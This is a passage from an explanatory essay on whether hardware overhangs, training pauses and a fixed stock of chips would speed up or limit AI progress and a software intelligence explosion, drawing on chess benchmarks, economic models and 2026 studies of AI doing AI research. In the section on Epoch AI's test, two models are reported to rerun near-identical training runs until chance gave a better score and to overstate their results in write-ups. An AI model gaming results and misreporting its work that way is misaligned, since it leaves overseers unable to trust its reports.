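Other omissions make the counts too low. They exclude ordinary computers and gaming cards, which could run a system that needed only 10^13 FLOP/s. They also treat each copy as one person, but an AI that runs continuously can work more than four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week.

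The number of copies is also a poor guide to what they could achieve, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher may all get stuck on the same problem. But 170,000 copies of an excellent researcher would be a much larger research staff than any AI company employs. If the middle requirement is right, OpenAI could have run that many on the chips it had in 2025.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

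Chess allows a direct test of how large a hardware overhang can be. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) asked how small a computer could have done the same with a modern program.

The program was Stockfish 8, which doesn't use a neural network. hippke had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, simulating slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine in each game. He then used old benchmarks to work out which machines had matched each speed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486 desktop PC, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million.

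So an ordinary computer could have beaten the world champion three years before a supercomputer did, if anyone had known how to program it. The largest overhang in chess was a little more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, according to hippke. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke's follow-up, adds that Stockfish would have had a rating of about 3000 on a typical 1997 PC, well above Kasparov's.

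Hippke's test kept memory constant, which may have favoured the oldest machines, and his conversion from speeds to years could be off by up to two years. But these errors are small compared with a hundredfold difference in computing power.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to modern AI. The gap shrinks on computers older than the 486, because no program can do much with a very slow machine. Chess programs based on neural networks also perform worse on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000, and some networks were too big to run on old machines. Similarly, hippke expects that if AGI depends on a new type of hardware, such as chips with a lot of fast memory, older machines won't add to the overhang.

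Chess also had a large overhang without a sudden jump. If somebody had released Stockfish 8 in 1994, every new desktop PC could have played like a world champion within days. Instead, programmers improved their software over decades and used up the overhang gradually. The experiment shows that old hardware can do much more than people get out of it, but a jump also requires most of the missing software to arrive at once.

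### Would a pause in AI development build an overhang?

Some people argue against pausing AI development because a pause could create an overhang. If governments banned more capable AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train with far more compute as soon as the ban ended, and five years of progress might arrive in one. That would leave little time for safety researchers to study each new model or for society to adapt to it.

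If this happens with AI, we might expect it to have happened with other technologies that were held back while their inputs kept improving. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. Each case had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the inputs had improved. His short answer was that there are no good examples.

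The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, there was little more until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, but it didn't quite get back to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Few people spend serious money on this record. With a more important technology, people might have adopted the jet engine sooner, and progress might have been smoother. Heninger later checked the navies of the great powers between the world wars and found a somewhat similar pattern for the United States but not for the others.

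The United States banned alcohol during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, and then fully legalised it. American industry improved a lot in those years, so producers might have come back with much cheaper drink. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Optical cables fit the pattern best, with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid catch-up. The pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three new developments to work together. Heninger was interested in bans, so he reasonably set this case aside. But a technical obstacle followed by rapid progress is quite close to what Shulman and Sandberg described. His search is therefore evidence against overhangs caused by policy, and much weaker evidence about overhangs caused by difficult software.

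#### Why progress might not catch up

Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. First, governments rarely end a ban completely. Scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and had to follow strict new guidelines when they resumed. Second, a ban makes a technology less exciting, so investors and students go elsewhere, and the students are slow to come back. Third, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI companies buy most cutting-edge chips, so a ban on AI would give chipmakers less reason to improve them or build new factories.

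The last point is important for AI, but how far it applies depends on what the ban covers. If the ban stopped only large training runs, developers could still sell access to their existing models. Sevilla finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than capacity, so developers would probably keep buying chips to serve customers. They could then switch those chips to training as soon as the ban ended. A ban that also limited chip purchases would leave them with much less hardware to switch.

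A commenter on the AI Impacts blog thought the historical comparison was misleading. Most technologies improve through research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up if the research stops. With AI the bottleneck may be compute, which will get cheaper whether or not frontier development continues. This objection is fair, and the land speed record supports it, because the important input there also came from another industry. But it depends on compute continuing to get cheaper at about the same speed without its biggest customers.

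Algorithmic improvements could also accumulate. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that developers who couldn't use more compute would work harder on efficiency. Some of their methods might also work at large scale, and once larger training runs were legal again, the developers would benefit from more hardware and better algorithms at the same time.

Stein-Perlman's condition helps sort out these arguments. A pause leads to rapid progress later if, and only if, the restriction ends suddenly (or someone evades it) and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. Governments have some control over how suddenly a restriction ends, since they could raise a limit on training compute gradually instead of removing it all at once. Evasion is harder to deal with, because the longer a limit stays in place while chips get cheaper, the easier it is to break it secretly and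 get far ahead.

Even a complete catch-up would only return AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. But the overhang gives people less time with each new generation of AI after the pause, and they have to weigh this against the extra time they got during it. That extra time is more useful if researchers can make progress on safety with the models they already have.

### Sam Altman and the case for starting early

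Sam Altman drew a different policy conclusion from Shulman and Sandberg's argument, using it as a reason to develop AGI quickly. In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that if AGI came sooner, there would be less of a compute overhang, so takeoff would probably be slower.

In early 2024, news reports said Altman hoped to raise as much as $7 trillion to build chip factories and related infrastructure. Critics saw a contradiction, because if the danger is having too many chips when the software arrives, building more makes it worse.

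His defenders answered that new chips are dangerous mainly if they pile up unused. If every chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see the results as they scale up, and may notice problems while their systems are still weak. One defender, who worked on accelerators, added that chips designed for today's neural networks might be unable to run very different AI. The critics replied that new factories could make other chips too, and that a larger supply would lower prices for everyone. The critics have the stronger argument about specialisation, because GPUs can run almost any algorithm that involves a lot of parallel arithmetic.

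One critic used two thought experiments to show that neither speed nor delay is safer in itself. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on as before, AGI would come 20 years later but takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, takeoff would be both early and extremely fast. The safer choice depends on which input is the bottleneck. Anyone who thinks it is chips, and wants a slow takeoff, should want chip production to grow slowly.

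Altman's original argument also assumes that AI developers don't affect how fast the number of chips grows. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, which suggests that developers do have an effect. By showing that AI could be profitable, OpenAI got companies to build much more of the hardware that a later breakthrough could use.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

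Anthropic tried a very small pause in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

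The six-week delay can't create much of an overhang. If Anthropic's compute grows 4-fold a year, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so the January run could be only slightly larger than the one planned for November. The company's chips also aren't idle, since its research continues.

That is also why the delay may not slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate depends on how much progress comes from research rather than from new pretraining runs, and it leaves out Anthropic's other measures, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing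 it with one American company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a developer uses each new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

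To get a longer delay, Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The other chips would go to customers and safety research, so companies could keep buying chips and earning money from them. But companies would then have many chips that they could switch back to capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. If the company suddenly dropped the limit, that research would have more than three times as much compute without any new chips.

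## Whether better software can make up for a fixed stock of chips

A developer that can't get more chips can still run more efficient software on the ones it has. If researchers halve the computation a model needs, the same data centre can run twice as many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that language models have been doubling in efficiency about every six months, both in training and in use. That is about a fourfold gain each year, compared with threefold growth in the world's stock of AI chips in 2025.

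If chip production stopped tomorrow and software kept improving at that pace, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. Software progress might slow, though, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It might also speed up if AI took over the research and every improvement made the AI researchers more productive, a possibility known as the software intelligence explosion.

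### The condition for an explosion

Every improvement uses up one of the easier ideas. Developers have already removed duplicate text from their training data, for example, and they can't gain from that twice. Software progress accelerates only if each improvement adds research capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Economists answer this question with one number, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the number is above 1, software progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Suppose that AI does all the research on those chips and that the total takes a year to double. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it will take less than a year only if software efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime.

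- If the returns are 2, efficiency doubles twice, and the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but with four times the workforce it takes only six months. The next doubling takes three months.
- If the returns are 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold. The next doubling takes 1.4 years and the one after that takes two, so progress keeps slowing down.

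Researchers estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with several others.

| Field | Central estimate of the returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
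| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above the threshold, but only one range lies entirely above it.

These estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. If developers discover the design early but measure its benefit only after their runs have grown, they count some of the benefit of extra chips as software progress.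 They would not get that part of the gain with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested them at 2025's scale, it might find them only 2.5 times as efficient.

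That lowers progress from 1.7 doublings a year to 1.3, or by about a quarter. Returns of 1.89 would stay above the threshold after a cut of that size, but returns of 1.07 would fall below it. The effect can be much larger over a longer period. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

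### Experiments need chips too

Estimating the returns from the number of researchers leaves out the chips they need for experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, most of whom named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already delayed by a wait for chips, so much more thinking wouldn't speed things up enormously.

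Training causes a further delay, because an improved model can't help with research until someone has trained it, which may take months. Forethought suggests that better algorithms would shorten both delays, since experiments and training runs would need less computation.

To work out how much a fixed stock of chips would slow research down, economists use a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

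Here K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight a reflects how important compute is now, and r describes how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution, the more common measure, is 1/(1 − r).

When r is 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and more labour always speeds up progress, though by less and less. When r is negative, the pace has a ceiling, because L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/r).

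If r = −0.2 and AI increases research labour 1,000-fold, L^r is about 0.25, and its average with the 1 for compute is about 0.63. Raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace about 10 times today's. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 times today's | none |
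| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

The value of r matters much less at first. With 10 times the labour, the pace is 3.2 times today's at r = 0 and 2.4 times at r = −0.4. Developers could therefore get a substantial speed-up from their first AI researchers even if they were close to a low ceiling.

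The ceiling also depends on a, compute's share of spending. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which is roughly an even split, though compute's share is nearer 60%. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 13 at r = −0.2, and from 6 to under 4 at r = −0.4.

The formula also assumes that a developer can use 1,000 times as many researchers productively. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also needs ways to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, are one tool for this. If such tools improve too slowly, extra researchers will get in each other's way even with plenty of chips.

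### Epoch AI and Tom Davidson on the ceiling

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that an explosion would soon run out of compute. It knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it used one from a study of US manufacturing. That study had found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital (machinery and buildings), which corresponds to r = −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that at that value an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

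In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson replied that a software intelligence explosion means a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, with no added hardware. If efficiency doubles every six months, a gain of that size takes about eight years, so achieving it within a year would require an average pace more than eight times today's. The ceiling of 6 on the speed-up is too low for that. A ceiling of 32 is high enough, but even 1,000 times the labour would only just be enough to reach the required pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

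Davidson argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists' estimates of r range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 6, although the true ceiling could be lower or higher.

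Estimates of r also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, firms also adjust in the long run by buying different machines, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't do.

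His point about the quality of workers is harder to dismiss. The economic studies measure what happens when a firm has more workers, not what happens when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster, which matches Epoch AI's ceiling without any superhuman researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right and AI systems can become better researchers than the best people, the ceiling would have to be well above six.

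Davidson also argues that the formula should count experiments instead of chips, because researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability. The formula's ceiling is proportional to K, so counting experiments would then raise a ceiling of 6 to nearly 60.

AI researchers may also be able to work around a shortage of experiments by stopping unpromising trials early, making every part of the code faster, or improving the tools around a model without retraining it. A washing-machine factory has few such options. Davidson thinks developers would use whichever approach needed the least compute, so the explosion would fail only if chips were a bottleneck for every approach.

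For these reasons he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is his judgement of what very capable researchers could do, informed by conversations with AI researchers. It is consistent with the interviews in which researchers named experiments as the main constraint, because experiments can be the main constraint and still allow progress 30 times as fast as today's.

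Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that an explosion happens despite limited compute, and says he isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI's conclusion. He mainly disagrees about timing, as he expects a shortage of compute to matter little in the early stages and possibly a great deal after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

### Do experiments have to be large?

Sceptics accept that better algorithms let a developer run more trials on models of a fixed ability, but they argue that the trials that matter may be those close in size to the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't reduce the compute those trials need relative to frontier runs, because the same algorithms also make the frontier models better.

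Suppose a developer has 10^27 FLOP a year for research and its largest training run takes 10^26. If a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as that run, the developer can run 1,000 of them a year. If research compute then triples while the largest run grows fivefold, it has enough for only 600. Better software would not change the number of experiments if the stock of chips and the size of the largest run both stayed the same.

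Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments the world could run fell, but he sees no sign that progress slowed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time. Since late 2022, staff at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year. Steady progress from a rapidly growing workforce could mean that researchers made up for the missing experiments, or that most of the new researchers added little because they didn't have enough experiments to run.

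A similar dispute concerns the total amount of compute. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* points out that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. If labour and compute could barely replace each other, such lopsided growth should have left one of them almost useless, yet companies still pay a lot for both. The reply is again that the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow at that rate. If researchers had got all those chips but never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the extra chips would probably have stopped helping long ago.

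Critics of a low ceiling also imagine a company with OpenAI's chips, whose staff all think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If replacing those workers with OpenAI's actual staff would speed up progress a lot, it would be a strange coincidence if a further improvement of the same size hardly helped. Someone who believes in a low ceiling has to accept that coincidence or explain why today's researchers happen to be near the limit.

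Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones very well. The Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, became known through a contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, and developers later used it for much larger models such as Kimi K2. It is unclear how often this happens, because successes are easy to remember and nobody keeps a list of ideas that worked in a small test and then failed at full size.

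Algorithms that depend on scale cause the opposite problem. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a researcher who tested the new design with 10^20 FLOP would see a 10% improvement and might reasonably drop it. Someone who tested it at several small sizes could notice that the benefit was growing and predict how large it would be at greater scale. AI researchers who were much better at such predictions would need fewer large experiments, so labour would replace compute more easily than it does now.

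### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure r in AI companies instead of relying on estimates from factories. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method uses prices. Over the decade, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute easily replaces labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If the two are useful only in fixed proportions, the ratio should have stayed about the same. The equation is

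ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about σ%.

Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and research labour. When the elasticity is above 1, a fixed stock of chips does not cap research output as labour grows, so on this estimate a chip shortage would not stop an intelligence explosion.

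They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used for training. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

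The results conflict because a FLOP got cheaper, while frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the input is raw compute, they were shifting money towards something that was getting cheaper, as you would expect if it could replace staff. But large experiments were getting more expensive, so if those are the input, the same shift suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

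The data can't settle which description is right. Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input, so this favours counting experiments. But the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and then estimated how companies had responded to changes in their price. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

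It wouldn't matter whether the true ratio was a half or a tenth if it had stayed constant, but it probably didn't. Denain and Wu's spending figures use different definitions, but they suggest that companies divide their compute quite differently. The employee counts also include people who don't do research, which is a problem unless their share stayed the same.

According to Whitfill and Wu, an explosion is possible with an elasticity above 1 if the returns to research are high enough. With an elasticity below 1, software progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

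This second conclusion is about acceleration without limit. If r is −0.2, the elasticity is below 1 and the fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, but by then the pace of progress could be many times today's.

### Making AI cheaper and making it more capable

The models discussed so far treat all research labour as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his model from October 2026 separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

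An explosion requires AI to take on more research tasks and to need less compute for each one. If AI writes code with less and less compute but only people can choose what to work on, research soon moves only as fast as people make those choices. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

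Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software and research tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs a person. He attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

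The returns for efficiency are much closer to the threshold. He estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold. That gives the returns of 1.07 in the earlier table, and a reduction of only 6% would bring them down to the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects how he chose the ranges. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

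In this model, whether software can make up for a fixed stock of chips depends mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the part of the chip argument that Davidson and Epoch AI were discussing. It counts only the compute needed to run AI researchers. Including compute for experiments could only make an explosion harder, so the 49% is too high in this respect.

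Other omissions may make the model's estimate too low. In the model, AI never takes over all of the research, although some forecasters expect it to within a few years. The model also treats better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue as just another gain in efficiency. Yet such judgement is one of the main ways AI could reduce the number of experiments needed, because a researcher who picks the right idea first doesn't have to test the others.

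### AI systems doing AI research

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The ideal experiment would give equally good research teams very different amounts of compute and compare their progress. The tests published in late 2026 mostly measure how good AI systems are at research, but also provide some evidence about compute.

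Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, as much as one chip provides in about four months, to beat a strong existing method for improving a model after pretraining. The human-invented method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

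On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Epoch AI also tested models that had access to the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when given the text of the paper.

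These failures look more like a lack of skill than a lack of chips. The models used part of their compute on runs that could teach them nothing, and they struggled to carry out an idea even when they were given one. A better researcher would have achieved more with the same 3,000 hours, which supports Davidson's view that skill can get more out of a fixed supply of compute. But both models had the same amount of compute, so the test can't show whether ten times as many chips would have helped.

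*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents now make progress on research tasks when a computer can easily check the result, but much of AI research produces results that a computer can't easily check.

Better models save researchers' time on well-defined work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR counted hours of active human work, so the result doesn't measure how much faster a whole research programme would go if researchers also had to wait for chips.

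OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reports measurements from the company's own research teams, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software.

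That weakness matters because good inference software is one of the main ways to get more AI labour out of each chip, and in Tadepalli's model this kind of efficiency is the likely limit on an explosion. In October, agents were still bad at some of the work that would do most to relieve a shortage of chips. But the overall success rate had doubled in seven months, so they may not stay bad at it for long.

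Agents also use a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer that runs more agents has fewer chips left for the experiments those agents propose. The formula leaves this out because it holds compute for experiments constant as labour grows.

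The clearest evidence that chips were scarce comes from a change in security rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model from 7 August, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number used for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

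Researchers therefore had other work ready for almost all of the chips that became free, as you would expect if a chip shortage was limiting how many experiments they ran. This doesn't show how useful the extra experiments were, since people can usually find some use for idle chips.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher in August is harder to interpret. Better agents may have helped researchers run more, but the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In the formula, compute also becomes more important as labour grows relative to it, whenever r is negative. Today, with a = 0.5, 1% more compute or 1% more labour would speed up progress by about 0.5%. With r = −0.4 and 1,000 times as much labour, 1% more compute would add 0.94%, and 1% more labour only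 0.06%.

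## How a chip shortage changes the speed of AI progress

AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping factories make more chips. Each creates a feedback loop, because the improved AI can do more of the same work. The loops run at very different speeds, and a chip shortage weakens some much more than others.

### Three feedback loops

The software loop, in which AI improves AI software, is the one that could lead to a software intelligence explosion. Some gains arrive almost immediately, such as better prompts, better tools or a more efficient way to run an existing model. Others arrive only after the developer trains a new model, which takes months.

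In the chip-design loop, AI designs a more efficient accelerator. Even if AI cut the design time to weeks, factories would still need about five months to make the chips. In his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson assumed that a hardware improvement takes a year on average to reach production. It would then take months or years more for the new chips to make up much of the world's computing power.

In the chip-production loop, AI helps people build and run factories, or earns the money to pay for them. A new factory takes three to five years to reach mass production, but AI could increase output at existing ones sooner. In the earlier example, 70% of the dies on a wafer worked, and the wafer produced 20 accelerators. If AI helped engineers raise the share of working dies to 90%, the same wafer would produce about 25.

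A shortage slows the software loop least, because that loop can continue on the chips a developer already has. It slows the chip-design loop more, because a better design only improves chips that factories haven't made yet. Suppose a new design doubles the computing power that factories get from the same wafers and memory. If the world's stock of computing power would have tripled in a year without the new design, it grows fivefold with it, ending the year two thirds larger than it would have been. If a severe shortage would have limited growth to 20%, the new design raises growth to 40%, and the stock ends the year only 17% larger than it would have been.

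A shortage slows the chip-production loop most, because that loop depends on the things that are scarce, such as lithography machines and people who know how to run a chip factory. Even when high prices give companies a reason to expand, they can't do it in months. So almost all of any acceleration over a single year would have to come from software, though the hardware loops could matter a great deal over five years.

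### The time needed to retrain a model

In March 2025, training a frontier model took about three months, and releases were one to two years apart. If research became ten times as fast but training still took as long, training would take up most of the time between releases.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it. A developer can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to make its next model smarter, or to train an equally smart model in half the time. Forethought's rough median guess is that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If the developer spends one more doubling on shorter training runs, it needs six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay in extreme scenarios.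 If the pace would otherwise double every time software doubled, the developer would need two software doublings instead of one to double the pace.

A simple spreadsheet model in the same research note gives a much longer delay. In this model, AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days and software is doubling about once a month. AI capabilities then reach infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, or about 10 months if developers have already shortened their runs to 30 days. (In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.) The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up.

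A chip shortage makes such preparation harder. A developer with plenty of chips could shorten a run by using more of them at once, but one with a fixed stock has to find more efficient methods or take chips from customers and experiments.

A delay that recurs with every model may slow progress by less than the sum of the delays, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock simulated a compulsory wait before each new model could help with research, and found that it delayed superintelligence by only two to three times the length of a single wait. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

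### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy combined all these loops in one economic model. Its forecasts are out of date, but the model is still useful for seeing where hardware limits affect the speed of takeoff. The calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate the distance. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.
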